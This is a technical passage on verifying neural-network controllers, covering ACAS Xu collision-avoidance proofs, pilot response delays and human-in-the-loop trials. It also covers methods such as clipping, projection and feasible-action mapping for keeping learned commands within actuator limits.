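The reward $R$ penalises near-collisions and unnecessary alerts, $T$ is the probability that state $s'$ follows, and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. The system then gives the advisory with the highest score. The table has a training envelope even before a network is involved, because $T$ contains an assumption about how fast the aircraft turns or climbs after an advisory.

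*Remote pilot modelling for evaluation of ACAS Xu*, by Stroeve, Villanueva-Cañizares and Dean, describes the expected response to the system's advisories. The pilot should respond to the first resolution advisory (an instruction to manoeuvre at once) within 5 seconds and to later ones within 2.5 seconds. The aircraft should then turn at 3 degrees per second or accelerate vertically at 0.25 or 0.33 g. The example aircraft, with its 25-degree bank limit, can't turn at that rate above about 170 knots.

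Stroeve and colleagues put the total size of the tables at 5 GB. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020) puts it at over 2 GB, which is still too much for older avionics. Researchers therefore trained 45 small neural networks to approximate an early version of the tables in about 3 MB. Studies of these networks are now mostly of historical and methodological interest, since the standardised ACAS Xu uses the tables.

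### Proving that no collision is reachable

A simulation tests one encounter at a time, whereas reachability analysis computes every state the system can reach under any response within chosen bounds. In 2019, Julian and Kochenderfer applied it to two of their own research systems, VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS, which they modelled on early versions of ACAS X because parts of ACAS X were not public. They defined a near-collision as less than 500 feet of horizontal separation and less than 100 feet of vertical separation.

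The method divides the possible encounters into small cells. For each cell, the verification tool ReluVal finds every advisory the network could give anywhere inside it, using bounds on the outputs like those in the previous section. The analysis calculates where the aircraft could be one second later and marks every cell that overlaps this region. It repeats this calculation from every marked cell. If the set of marked cells stops changing and never includes a near-collision, the system is safe for as long as the aircraft respond within the assumed bounds.

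One step of the vertical case shows how the bounds enter. If the other aircraft flies level at a relative altitude $h$, and one's own aircraft has climb rate $v$ and vertical acceleration $a$, the relative altitude one second later is

$$h' = h - v - \tfrac{1}{2}a$$

In one cell, the other aircraft is 200 to 210 feet above the controlled aircraft, which is climbing at 0 to 2 feet per second. The network advises a descent. If the controlled aircraft accelerates downward at exactly 12.2 ft/s², the other aircraft will be 204.1 to 216.1 feet above it after one second. If the acceleration can be anything from 7.2 to 17.2 ft/s², the range widens to 201.6 to 218.6 feet. The extra width carries over into the next step, so a looser bound on the response eventually makes a near-collision reachable.

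Julian and Kochenderfer widened the acceleration bounds in steps, which is the degradation test in the form of a proof:

| Bounds widened by (ft/s²) | Smallest vertical separation when the aircraft first meet (ft) | Proof |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 390 | Holds |
| 2 | 215 | Holds |
| 4 | 113 | Holds |
| 5 | 101 | Holds |
| 6 | 12 | Fails |

At 5 ft/s² the separation is one foot above the threshold. The aircraft may then respond to a first advisory with anything from 7.2 to 17.2 ft/s², or 0.22 to 0.53 g, a range that includes the 0.25 g of the ACAS Xu standard. So on acceleration alone, the expected response is just inside the boundary. But this result assumes that the pilot responds at once, that the other aircraft stays level, and that flying between advisories is gentler than the table assumed. With the original bounds, an aircraft that is clear of conflict may accelerate at no more than 3 ft/s²,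 whereas the table allowed up to 10.7.

Adding a 3-second pilot delay made near-collisions reachable even with the original bounds. The sideways-distance formula can't capture the reason. Suppose the other aircraft is slightly above and the network advises a descent, but the pilot is still following an older advisory to climb. Once the aircraft has climbed past the other one, the network may reverse its advice to a climb, which the pilot will again follow late. The proof held after Julian and Kochenderfer added a rule that blocks a second reversal. A faster pilot would also have helped, but the rule fixes the interaction between the delay and the advice. The test covers a delay of only 3 seconds, while ACAS Xu allows 5.

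The proof for turns was much more fragile. The table for HorizontalCAS assumed 2 to 4 degrees per second for a strong turn, but the proof required exactly 3.5, with speeds fixed at 200 and 185 feet per second. It guaranteed a separation of 1,046 feet, but relaxing the turn rates slightly made a near-collision reachable. Julian and Kochenderfer then trained new networks that alert more often, and the proof for those networks held with a tolerance of 0.2 degrees per second. It therefore covers strong turns of 3.3 to 3.7 degrees per second, which excludes an aircraft making the standard turn of 3 degrees per second.

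The proof can fail even if the aircraft would not collide, because the method may count unreachable states as reachable. It assumes that any advisory possible somewhere in a cell is possible everywhere in it, and it rounds the next states outward to whole cells. Smaller cells reduce this error but take longer to analyse. The turning case already needed 74.1 million cells and 227 hours of processor time. When the team allowed for position errors of 5% of the range, the network analysis took about a hundred times as long, and the proof failed.

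### Collisions with a perfect response

Clavière and colleagues pointed out another gap in the 2019 proof, which checks for near-collisions only once per second. Two aircraft approaching each other at 700 and 600 feet per second close by 1,300 feet between checks, more than the 1,000-foot diameter of the collision zone. The group's own analysis of the prototype ACAS Xu networks covers the motion between checks. After about 12 days of computation, they had proved 90.3% of the starting states safe at those two speeds, but the result for the rest was inconclusive.

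Two years later, *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) reported definite failures, even under assumptions that favored the networks. The sensors were perfect, the other aircraft flew straight at constant speed, and the aircraft using the networks followed each advisory instantly and exactly, turning at 1.5 degrees per second for a weak turn and 3 for a strong one. Bak and Tran worked backwards from collisions to find the earlier states that could have led to them. To make this manageable, they rounded the state to a grid before passing it to the network, so that they could run the network on every possible input.

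The search usually found a collision in less than a minute. Bak and Tran then replayed the starting states with the original networks, without the rounding, and the aircraft still collided. In one case, the network commanded a turn as soon as the other aircraft came within range, but its own aircraft flew too slowly to get out of the way. In another, the aircraft was already moving away from the other's path, and the network turned it back. In a third, the network's advice changed suddenly when the angle to the other aircraft jumped from −180 to +180 degrees. Preventing the first collision may require a longer sensor range, but the other two resulted from faults in the network's advice.

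They also compared the backward search with random testing. Batches of 1.5 million simulated encounters between aircraft at the same altitude averaged 17 collisions each. For aircraft that started at different altitudes, the average was 0.07, so about 93% of batches would contain no collisions. The collisions in the random tests mostly involved a slow own aircraft and a fast intruder. At equal altitude, none occurred with the own aircraft flying faster than 452 feet per second, whereas the backward search found one at 882.

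Bak and Tran did prove the rounded system safe when its own aircraft flew at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, or about 590 to 710 knots. By the turn-rate formula, a strong turn at those speeds needs 58 to 63 degrees of bank. At 25 degrees of bank, the aircraft would turn at less than 1 degree per second. The proof therefore holds only for commands that few uncrewed aircraft could carry out.

These results are consistent with the 2019 proof, which concerned other networks at two fixed speeds. Bak and Tran also proved the rounded version of the prototype safe at those speeds, in about a minute on a 128-processor server. Later work has looked for proofs that hold without a time limit. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) checks networks for vertical avoidance against a set of manoeuvres that Jeannin and colleagues had proved safe. This avoids analysing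 the network and the aircraft's motion together, but the guarantee still depends on the motion assumed in the earlier proof. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) proposes a design approach to certifying neural networks.

### Delays that help and delays that hurt

A slower response doesn't always make things worse, so an engineer can't rely on finding the boundary by repeatedly halving the interval between a delay that passes the test and one that fails. Stroeve and colleagues simulated ACAS Xu in 36 encounters between two aircraft on collision courses, with both pilots following its earlier, less urgent guidance on keeping clear of traffic. In one encounter, with a response delay of 14.5 seconds, the aircraft swung back and forth a few times and then passed each other. With a delay of 4.5 seconds, each aircraft kept turning away and back in response to the other, and they had still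 not passed each other when the simulation ended.

The shorter delay was clearly better by another measure, the number of urgent resolution advisories. When the pilots manoeuvred only horizontally, none of the 36 encounters led to one with the shorter delay, but ten did with the longer delay. A degradation test should therefore measure both whether the aircraft stay apart and whether they reach their destinations, and it should cover a full grid of delays.

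*Intent-Aware MPC for Aircraft Detect-and-Avoid with Response Delay* (Bahari Kordabad, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compares ACAS Xu with a controller that plans for the delay. This controller uses model predictive control, which repeatedly calculates the best sequence of future commands, in this case for the next two minutes. If the aircraft responds 12 seconds late, an ordinary controller sends the first command in its plan, which takes effect 12 seconds after the moment it was meant for. The delay-aware controller sends the command planned for 12 seconds ahead. If the delay varies, it uses the average delay.

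The simulated aircraft could turn at up to 2 degrees per second. With perfect sensors and the same system on both aircraft, the results for eight encounters were:

| Response delay | ACAS Xu, separation lost | ACAS Xu, near-collisions | Delay-aware, separation lost | ACAS Xu, extra distance flown | Delay-aware, extra distance flown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 1 of 8 | 0 | 0 | 12.6 km | 1.8 km |
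| 4 s | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12.5 km | 1.9 km |
| 12 s | 2 of 8 | 1 of 8 | 0 | 7.5 km | 2.7 km |

ACAS Xu again did better with a 4-second delay than with a 1-second delay, but the difference was only one encounter out of eight. The delay-aware controller never lost separation in these encounters, but the extra distance it flew rose by about half as the delay grew. With sensor errors, a 12-second delay and only one aircraft equipped, the delay-aware controller lost separation in 12.5% of runs, compared with 50.6% for ACAS Xu.

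The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of planning for the delay, because the new controller also received the other aircraft's planned route and ACAS Xu did not. Bahari Kordabad and colleagues also ran their own controller with and without the delay correction. The correction reduced the oscillations, but they show this only in plotted flight paths. They report near-collisions in 29.25% of the ACAS Xu runs but loss of separation in only 27%. At least one of these figures must be wrong, because every near-collision is also a loss of separation.

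### A fault in the display

The delays so far were all assumed, but in June 2019 NASA measured how real pilots responded. *ACAS-Xu Run 5 HITL (June 2019)* (Monk, Keeler and colleagues, 2020) reports the results. Sixteen active-duty pilots of uncrewed aircraft flew a simulated MQ-9 from a ground control station while former controllers acted as air traffic control. The aircraft cruised at 160 knots, turned at 3 degrees per second and climbed or descended at 1,000 feet per minute.

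One class of alert meant that pilots should consult air traffic control and then manoeuvre soon to keep a safe separation. After these alerts, pilots lost separation from cooperative traffic (aircraft that broadcast their position) nine times. In six of those cases, the display had wrongly shown a climb or descent as safe.

ACAS Xu gives this guidance as vertical speeds, but the ground station displayed it as altitudes, using a simple conversion that ignored how fast the aircraft could climb. Suppose the guidance rules out any climb slower than 2,000 feet per minute, and the other aircraft is 30 seconds away. A climb at 2,000 feet per minute gains 1,000 feet in that time, so the display shows an altitude 1,000 feet higher as safe. The pilot selects that altitude, but the aircraft climbs at its usual 1,000 feet per minute and has gained only 500 feet when the two meet. Monk and colleagues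 conclude that the display should have marked all altitudes in that direction as unsafe once the guidance required more than 1,000 feet per minute.

ACAS Xu's guidance correctly called for a faster climb, but the interface converted it into an infeasible command, so the fault was not in a network. The scaling error on the robotic fish was similar. Of the other three losses, one followed a poor choice of manoeuvre, one followed a return to course too early, and one followed a long wait for air traffic control on a busy frequency.

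In an engineering analysis before the trial, pilots had already taken an average of 7.4 seconds to respond to advisories to turn and 9.1 seconds to combined advisories to turn and climb or descend, well over the assumed 5 seconds. They met that assumption only for purely vertical advisories, at 4.5 seconds. They responded no faster to later advisories, for which the assumed time is 2.5 seconds.

The team therefore changed the ground station to fill in the advised heading or vertical speed automatically, so that the pilot only had to click "Send". In the trial, the average response to a first advisory was 2.9 seconds, and 97% of responses met the 5-second limit. For later advisories, the average was 2.7 seconds, and 70% met the 2.5-second limit. An aircraft flying at 160 knots moves about 590 metres sideways in 20 seconds if it starts its turn after 2.9 seconds, compared with about 330 metres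 if it starts after 7.4. This improvement required no change to the avoidance logic.

Advisories can also change faster than pilots can follow them. In early tests, the advised heading changed as often as once per second, so the team limited the display to one change every 5 seconds. Pilots still followed only 51% of the updated headings, often because they were already turning in the right direction. A later version of ACAS Xu included a similar limit.

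A related system, ACAS Xr, is designed for helicopters and similar aircraft, which have less climbing ability. In *Assessing Helicopter Pilots' Detect and Avoid and Collision Avoidance Performance*, Rorie, Smith and colleagues tested it with six pilots in a full-motion simulator. The pilots flew with control sticks and consistently responded to resolution advisories in under 5 seconds. But while hovering with one of the system's two configurations, they failed to comply fully with 40% of advisories, because the system issued advisories to descend when they were already close to the ground.

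### Hardware-in-the-loop tests

A hardware-in-the-loop test puts real equipment into a simulated system, as NASA's trial did with real people. The learned controller runs on the computer that the vehicle will use, and its commands go to as many of the real electronics and actuators as possible. A simulator calculates the vehicle's motion from their measured response and sends the controller the sensor readings that this motion would produce.

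Such a test can reveal limits that nobody thought to model. For Batista and colleagues' boat, the team would send the thrust commands through the real microcontroller and feed its output signals to a simulated hull. The 2-second reversal would appear in the simulated motion even if nobody knew about the rate limiter. The test also includes the computer's real processing time and any delays or lost messages on the connections.

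Starting with one component and adding the rest in stages helps the engineer trace a new failure to the part just added. The engineer can then repeat the degradation test on the hardware by delaying commands by a set time, lowering the supply voltage or increasing the load on an actuator. Hardware tests run in real time, so 3,000 one-minute encounters would take 50 hours. It's therefore better to do most of the search for the boundary in software and use hardware to test the cases closest to it.

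A bench test can still overstate an actuator's performance. A servo that moves a control surface in still air has less force to overcome than it would in flight, and a laboratory power supply may hold its voltage when a battery would not. The team has to reproduce the aerodynamic load and the battery's voltage drop, or correct for them using the measurements made at the extremes.

### Building up to the limits in real trials

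Real trials should begin well inside the performance envelope, with low speed, a full battery, gentle commands and plenty of space. The team then changes one condition at a time. Before each trial, it predicts the response and decides how far the actual response can differ from the prediction before it stops the series.

Suppose a team tests the example aircraft with a simulator that still lacks the bank limit. The learned controller commands 3 degrees per second for 20 seconds at increasing speeds:

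| Speed | Predicted sideways movement | Actual movement with a 25-degree bank limit |
|---|---|---|
| 160 knots | 790 m | 790 m |
| 190 knots | 930 m | 850 m |
| 240 knots | 1,180 m | 870 m |
| 300 knots | 1,470 m | 890 m |

The first trial shows no problem. At 190 knots, the aircraft falls 80 metres short, which is enough to stop the series and look for the cause. A team that went straight from 160 to 300 knots would discover the same error as a shortfall of 580 metres. The trials can use a virtual obstacle that exists only in the controller's inputs, so a late turn is harmless as long as the air around the aircraft is clear for the widest turn it could make.

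Slow trials alone are weak evidence that a controller stays within the platform's limits. The controller that made KAIST Hound fall at 5 m/s had kept its torques within the motors' real limits below 3 m/s. The trials therefore have to approach the highest speed, heaviest load and lowest battery charge that the team intends to allow in operation, and the team can claim to have tested the system only within those limits.

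Some test aircraft also allow a degraded response in real flight. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) uses one of them, the VISTA F-16, to implement a method for keeping an aircraft within safety limits. The VISTA is modified to imitate the handling of other aircraft, so a team could make a jet like this respond slowly at a safe altitude and check whether the controller fails where the simulation predicted. If it fails earlier, the team should correct the simulator and repeat the degradation test before flying any faster.

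## Keeping commands within the limits

Testing and retraining can make infeasible commands rare, but they can't rule them out, so most systems also need a limiter, which turns an infeasible command into a feasible one before it reaches the actuators. The limiter can be separate software that runs after the network, or the last layer of the network itself. Enforcing a fixed limit on a single command takes one line of code, but it takes considerably more to enforce a limit that several commands share or one that depends on what the machine must be able to do later.

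### Limits on a single command

The simplest limiter clips the raw output $\hat u$ to the largest command that is feasible in the current state $x$:

$$u = \min\big(u_{\max}(x),\ \max(-u_{\max}(x),\ \hat u)\big)$$

Clipping takes two comparisons per command. At 300 knots, it would cap turn-rate commands at 1.7 degrees per second for the aircraft with the 25-degree bank limit. Clipping suits a controller that already works and only occasionally exceeds a limit. Its main weakness is that it treats each command separately, so it can't enforce a limit on a combination of commands.

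A bounded output function puts the limit inside the network:

$$u = u_{\max}(x)\,\tanh(z)$$

where $z$ is the value before the function. This is usually the better choice for a controller trained from scratch, because out-of-range commands never occur, even during training. The typical failure is slow learning near the limit. At $z = 3$ the output is at 99.5% of the limit, and the slope of the function is 1% of its slope at zero, so a network that has drifted there by mistake needs many updates to get back. Like clipping, the function can't handle a limit on a weighted sum of commands, as Kasaura, Miura and colleagues (2023) point out in *Benchmarking Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Robotics Control with Action Constraints*.

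Neither method limits how fast the command changes. For that, the network can output a change instead of a value:

$$u_t = \text{clip}\big(u_{t-1} + r\,\Delta t\,\tanh(z_t),\ -u_{\max},\ u_{\max}\big)$$

For the invented thruster, which allows a change of 0.17 per command, a full reversal from −0.92 to +0.92 takes 11 commands. The network needs $u_{t-1}$ as an input because the same sensor readings can require different changes depending on the current thrust. When a network outputs changes, a one-step sensor glitch also leaves an offset until later commands cancel it, whereas a network that outputs values recovers at the next reading. Outputting changes is worthwhile despite these drawbacks when the rate limit is the one the controller repeatedly reaches.

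It is also possible to discourage large changes instead of preventing them. Li and van Kampen (2025), in *Action-Increment-Constrained Policy Optimization for Smooth Online Adaptive Critic Flight Control*, train a controller while it flies a simulated air vehicle. It has to track a commanded angle of attack (the angle between the vehicle and the oncoming air), and an over-sensitive network can make the control surface oscillate or saturate. Their method derives a limit on the change between commands from the actuator's rate limit, then adjusts the weight $\lambda$ of a penalty automatically. In its simplest form, an update of this kind is

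$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(|u_t - u_{t-1}| - r\,\Delta t)\big)$$

with a small step size $\eta$. The weight grows while the changes are too large and shrinks when they are within the limit, which saves the engineer from tuning it by hand. In simulation the vehicle tracked its target better and oscillated less than with an earlier method that had no smoothing. The study assumes noise-free measurements of the whole state, though, and sensor noise is a common cause of jumpy commands. A penalty also guarantees nothing about any single command, so the engineer would still want a hard limit behind it.

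### Masking a list of commands

Some controllers choose from a fixed list. Masking gives every infeasible option a probability of zero and rescales the rest:

$$\pi'(a) = \frac{\pi(a)\,m(a)}{\sum_b \pi(b)\,m(b)}$$

where $m(a)$ is 1 if option $a$ is feasible in the current state and 0 otherwise. Suppose the aircraft can choose turn rates of −3, −1.5, 0, 1.5 and 3 degrees per second, and the network gives them probabilities of 0.05, 0.05, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. At 300 knots the two turns at 3 degrees per second are infeasible. The other three options have a total probability of 0.55, so the gentle turn in the preferred direction rises from 0.3 to 0.55. The training algorithm has to use the rescaled probabilities too, or it will compute its updates for a controller that never ran.

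A mask can rule out every option. For example, if a thruster can be set only to −1, 0 or +1, but its thrust is now 0.5 and can change by at most 0.17 per command, all three options are infeasible. The list needs an option that is always available, such as "no change". Masking also takes much more computation when a limit couples many actuators. Twelve joints with five options each have 244 million combinations, and checking each joint separately doesn't show which combinations overload a shared battery.

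### Two motors that share a power limit

Two motors that share a power supply might have to satisfy $|u_1| + |u_2| \le 1$. If the controller outputs (0.9, 0.5), the total is 1.4, which exceeds the limit. Clipping each command at 1 changes nothing because both are below 1. Clipping each at 0.5 would always give a feasible command, but it rules out half of the feasible set, where one motor gets more than half of the shared limit.

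Projection finds the closest feasible command:

$$u = \arg\min_{v \in U(x)} \lVert v - \hat u \rVert^2$$

The excess is 0.4, and the shortest way back takes half of it from each motor, which gives (0.7, 0.3). Scaling divides both commands by 1.4 instead and gives about (0.64, 0.36). Kasaura and colleagues also test a smooth version of scaling that they call radial squashing. It draws a ray from a centre $c$ of the feasible set through the raw output, finds the point $b$ where the ray leaves the set, and computes

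$$u = c + \tanh\!\left(\frac{\lVert \hat u - c\rVert}{\lVert b - c\rVert}\right)(b - c)$$

With the centre at zero, the fraction is 1.4, its tanh is 0.885, and the result is (0.57, 0.32).

| Method | Command | Sum | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw output | (0.90, 0.50) | 1.40 | 0.40 | 1.8 |
| Clip each at 0.5 | (0.50, 0.50) | 1.00 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Projection | (0.70, 0.30) | 1.00 | 0.40 | 2.3 |
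| Scaling | (0.64, 0.36) | 1.00 | 0.29 | 1.8 |
| Radial squashing | (0.57, 0.32) | 0.89 | 0.25 | 1.8 |

The best result depends on what the motors do. On a two-thruster boat, the difference between the commands turns the boat, so projection preserves the turn but reduces forward thrust, which is probably what the engineer wants near an obstacle. If the commands are the wheel speeds of a small robot, their ratio sets the radius of its path. Scaling keeps the robot on the intended path at a lower speed, while projection makes it turn more tightly.

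Projection can also switch a motor off: it turns (1.5, 0.2) into (1, 0), while scaling leaves the second motor at 0.12. If one motor matters more, the engineer can weight the distance. Weighting errors in $u_1$ three times as heavily as errors in $u_2$ turns (0.9, 0.5) into (0.8, 0.2).

For this small example, projection takes a few lines of arithmetic. In general, it requires solving an optimisation problem at every step, which is a quadratic program if the limits are linear. Solvers can fail when the raw output is very far from the feasible set, so Kasaura and colleagues pass the outputs through tanh before projecting them. Scaling only requires finding the point where one ray leaves the set, which takes less computation, but the set must contain the whole line from the centre to that point.

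### Mapping the whole output range onto the feasible set

Scaling leaves feasible commands unchanged and moves infeasible ones to the boundary. A full mapping gives every possible output its own feasible command. *Bridging Reinforcement Learning and Optimal Control via Feasible Action Mapping* (Richter, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) does this in four steps. In the two-motor example, the raw outputs fill a square from −1 to 1 on each axis.

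1. Take the direction from the centre of the square to the output (0.9, 0.5).
2. Find how far that direction can be stretched before it leaves the square, here by a factor of 1.11.
3. Find the corresponding factor for the feasible set, here 0.71.
4. Multiply the output by 0.71 / 1.11, or 0.64.

The result is (0.58, 0.32). The corner (1, 1) becomes (0.5, 0.5), and (1, 0) stays the same. Every feasible command remains available, and no two outputs produce the same command. But if the feasible set is long and thin, this simple version crowds many outputs into the set's narrow parts, which slows learning. The method therefore first adjusts the direction to match the set's proportions.

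Richter and colleagues built their mapping for a table-tennis robot with eight joints. The network chooses a position and a velocity for each joint to reach 32 milliseconds later. Which pairs are reachable depends on the joint's current motion and its limits for position, velocity, acceleration and jerk. The mapping turns the network's output into a reachable pair, and an optimiser then plans the path to it. On average, the mapping takes 23 microseconds per joint and the planning takes 2.5 microseconds. The worst case for all eight joints on four processor cores was 466 microseconds, less than 1.5% of the 32 milliseconds available.

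In simulation, the team compared this method with four other controllers. One chose from each joint's full range of positions and velocities, and when it chose an unreachable pair, the optimiser got as close as it could. The other three chose only one quantity per joint. With five training runs each, the new method was significantly better than the others at returning the ball and at generating speed and topspin, but not at backspin or aiming. Its advantage was clearer when the network made decisions only about eight times a second, since each decision then commits the arm for longer. The real robot has beaten professional-level players in official matches, which shows that the mapping works within a very capable system, but all the comparisons with other methods were done in simulation.

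### Why a limiter added after training can spoil a controller

Suppose the aircraft can pass an obstacle on the left by turning at 3 degrees per second, or take a longer route on the right by turning at 1.5. If the controller was trained without a bank limit, it learned the shorter route. When its commands are then clipped to 1.7 degrees per second, it still goes left, turns too widely and hits the obstacle, even though the route on the right was within the limit.

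In *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Walter, Markgraf and colleagues (2025) argue more generally that a controller trained without a safeguard can come to rely on commands the safeguard will later forbid, without having learned the alternatives. Li and van Kampen cite a quadrotor study in which filtering the commands after training could cause persistent oscillations, so they included their own filter in the learning process.

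The harm from adding the limiter after training depends on how often it would change a command, which the engineer can check in the logs. If it would change one command in ten thousand, adding it late is probably harmless, as long as that command isn't the last-moment turn. If it would change one in five, the engineer should retrain with the limiter in place.

### How projection can remove the learning signal

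Training with the limiter in place has a difficulty of its own. Many algorithms improve the network by calculating how a small change in its output would change the reward. Near (0.9, 0.5), the projection for the two motors is

$$u_1 = \frac{1 + \hat u_1 - \hat u_2}{2}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{1 - \hat u_1 + \hat u_2}{2}$$

Suppose the best command is (0.5, 0.1), which is well inside the limit. The motors currently receive (0.7, 0.3), so both should slow down by the same amount. But if the network lowers both outputs slightly, to (0.85, 0.45), the projection still gives (0.7, 0.3). The reward doesn't change, and the calculation confirms it:

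$$\frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix}1 & -1\\ -1 & 1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}-1\\ -1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0\\ 0\end{pmatrix}$$

The vector on the left is the change that would increase the reward, and the zero on the right is what reaches the network. Training can stay stuck here indefinitely, even though a better, feasible command exists.

Projection removes one direction of the training signal, which leaves one direction when there are two commands and nothing when there is only one. Walter and colleagues blame this for two of ten training runs that never converged on a pendulum with one motor. One of ten runs also failed to converge without any safeguard, so the count alone is weak evidence. Scaling has the same flaw, because its result always adds up to 1. Radial squashing lets about 22% of the signal through in this example. With the full mapping, the signal that reaches the network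 is (−1, 0), so training lowers the first output but leaves the second unchanged.

One remedy is to add a penalty proportional to $\lVert u - \hat u\rVert^2$, the squared distance between the raw and the projected command. For the two motors, it pushes both outputs down equally, which is the direction in which the projection removes the gradient. In Walter and colleagues' experiments, training through a projection with this penalty performed about as well as training without a safeguard, although a few pendulum runs still got stuck. Too large a penalty can overcorrect and drive a tanh output into its flat region, where the gradient is close to zero.

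The effect of a safeguard also depends on the training algorithm. These are the average scores for balancing a simulated quadrotor, before any such remedy, where values closer to zero are better:

| Training algorithm | No safeguard | Projection | Radial mapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | −1,710 | −402 | −379 |
| SAC | −1,046 | −338 | −377 |
| SHAC | −157 | −333 | −251 |

PPO and SAC learn from sampled rewards, and the safeguards helped them by keeping the quadrotor away from states that offered little reward. SHAC calculates its updates by differentiating through the simulator and the safeguard, so the weakened gradient directly hurt its learning.

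On a household energy task, the same radial mapping was disastrous for PPO, whose score fell from about −2,700 to −339,000. Walter and colleagues attribute this to the best commands often lying on the boundary of the safe set. Under their mapping, a command reaches that boundary only if the raw output is at the very edge of its own range. So mapping looks preferable when good commands lie mostly inside the limits, and projection with a penalty when the machine has to work at its limits much of the time. (The averages for the energy task leave out runs that did not converge, which for PPO were two of ten without a safeguard and three of ten with projection.)

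Safeguards also make training slower. On the pendulum, projection multiplied the computing time by 4.5 to 5.1, and the radial mapping multiplied it by 7.5 to 9.9. Much of the extra time comes from using general-purpose solvers and computing the centre of the safe set at each step. A limit with a simple formula, such as the shared power limit, would add far less computing time.

### A simple baseline from 2023, and a later check on it

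An easier way to train with a projection is to treat it as part of the machine. The network outputs (0.9, 0.5), the simulator projects this to (0.7, 0.3), and the training algorithm records the reward under (0.9, 0.5). The algorithm never has to differentiate through the projection. The boat's training simulator handled the rate limiter this way.

In 2023, Kasaura and colleagues compared 13 algorithms on simulated robots, with ten training runs for each combination of algorithm and limit. This baseline did surprisingly well. Many of the algorithms use a second network, the critic, to estimate the reward that a command will lead to. Earlier work had often trained the critic on the projected commands. On a two-legged walker with a limit on its joints' combined power output, that approach scored 1,479 with the TD3 algorithm. Training the critic on the raw outputs scored 4,460, and adding a penalty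 for infeasible outputs raised this to 4,898. This is probably because a critic trained only on projected commands has no infeasible ones in its training data, but the update relies on its estimates for them.

Differentiating through an optimisation solver was so much slower that the team ran it on the larger robots only with small batches of data, and there it did not clearly beat the faster methods. Radial squashing was competitive on most tasks but, for reasons the study doesn't explain, failed badly on one, scoring −2.3 against 18.5 for the baseline with a penalty.

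These scores measure how well the robots performed with a projection always running, so they don't show that the networks had learned the limits. In *Leveraging Constraint Violation Signals For Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Brahmanage, Ling and Kumar (2025) counted how often the projection had to correct an action during training. For the SAC version of the baseline with a penalty, this happened on between 3% and 97% of time steps across eight tasks. A controller that needs such correction depends on its limiter, so moving it to a machine with a different limiter would be risky.

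Their own method learns the mapping instead of calculating it. It starts from a violation signal, the amount by which a command exceeds its limits. For the two motors at (0.9, 0.5), the signal is 0.4. An invertible network learns to turn random numbers into commands with a probability proportional to

$$e^{-1000\,\times\,\text{violation}}$$

so a command that exceeds the shared limit by just 0.01 is about 22,000 times less likely than a feasible one. The controller then learns to steer this mapping. No one has to collect examples of feasible commands first, which can be difficult when the limits have complicated shapes.

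Because the learned mapping is only approximate, Brahmanage and colleagues still project any command that falls outside the limits. On a six-joint running robot with a power limit, 5.0% of commands needed projection, compared with 46.7% for the baseline. The method had the lowest rate on six of the eight tasks, with similar rewards. An earlier method did better on the other two (0.03% against 1.70%, and 2.14% against 2.42%).

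Projection is only as reliable as its description of the limits. In two further tasks, a spaceship had to avoid walls, and the method had to estimate from data how each command would change the spaceship's distance from them. Even with projection, about 12% of episodes in one task and 11% in the other ended in a violation. A limiter built on a wrongly measured thrust or rate limit would fail in the same way, by passing infeasible commands as feasible.

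### Windup during saturation

A limiter can also upset any part of the controller that accumulates information over time. The classic case is an integral term, which adds up the error so that a persistent error produces a growing command:

$$I_{t+1} = I_t + k\,e_t\,\Delta t$$

Suppose the command is $I$, the gain $k$ is 1 per second, and the thruster saturates at 0.92. A steady error of 0.5 lasts for 4 seconds because the thruster is too weak to remove it. $I$ reaches 2.0, although everything above 0.92 has no effect. When the error changes to −0.5, the thrust should start falling at once, but $I$ takes another 2.2 seconds to fall from 2.0 to 0.92, and the thruster pushes the wrong way at full power the whole time. Engineers call this windup, and they usually prevent it by not adding to $I$ while the actuator is saturated, or by pulling $I$ back in proportion to the gap between the requested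 and the applied command.

Windup can occur in a learned controller even without an integral term. If the controller outputs changes to the command and the software adds them to the last requested value instead of the last applied one, the sum goes past the limit just as $I$ does. The formula for commanding changes avoids this because it clips the sum before storing it.

Recurrent networks, which carry an internal memory from one step to the next, are harder to inspect. If such a network was trained without saturation, its memory may build up during saturation to values that never occurred in training. Engineers can't simply clip the memory, because its numbers have no obvious physical meaning. They can supply the applied command as an input, include long periods of saturation in training, and test how long the controller takes to recover after each period.

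### Commands that leave no way out

All of these limiters can pass a command that is feasible now but makes a later violation unavoidable. A state is viable if at least one sequence of feasible commands keeps the machine within its limits from then on. For the robot joint approaching its end stop, with a distance $d$ left and a largest deceleration $a$, the viable speeds are

$$v \le \sqrt{2\,a\,d}$$

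The joint in the earlier example moved at 3 rad/s when the highest viable speed was 3.16 rad/s. Holding that speed for one more command lowered the highest viable speed to 2.76 rad/s, below the joint's actual speed. A limiter that clips only the present speed and acceleration would have allowed that command. If a low battery had cut the deceleration from 20 to 14 rad/s², 3 rad/s would have been too fast from the start.

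Fast aircraft need much more room to level off. A hypersonic glider diving at 10 degrees and 2,000 m/s, with enough lift for a net upward acceleration of 20 m/s², would follow an arc with a radius of $V^2/a$, or 200 kilometres, and lose about 3 kilometres of height before flying level. In thinner air, where the net upward acceleration might be only 10 m/s², it would lose about 6 kilometres. A controller could keep the angle of attack, the control surfaces and the rate of every command within limits until the glider was 2 kilometres above its minimum altitude, when no feasible command could stop it from dropping below that minimum.

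Richter and colleagues say their mapping guarantees feasibility only for the current step. The table-tennis robot has a longer-term guarantee because each 32-millisecond plan must also end in a state from which the joint can stay within its limits indefinitely. The set of such states is computed in advance, which is practical because each joint has only three state variables (position, velocity and acceleration). Such sets become much harder to compute as the number of variables grows. Walter and colleagues use sets that also allow for disturbances, which makes the sets smaller and more conservative.

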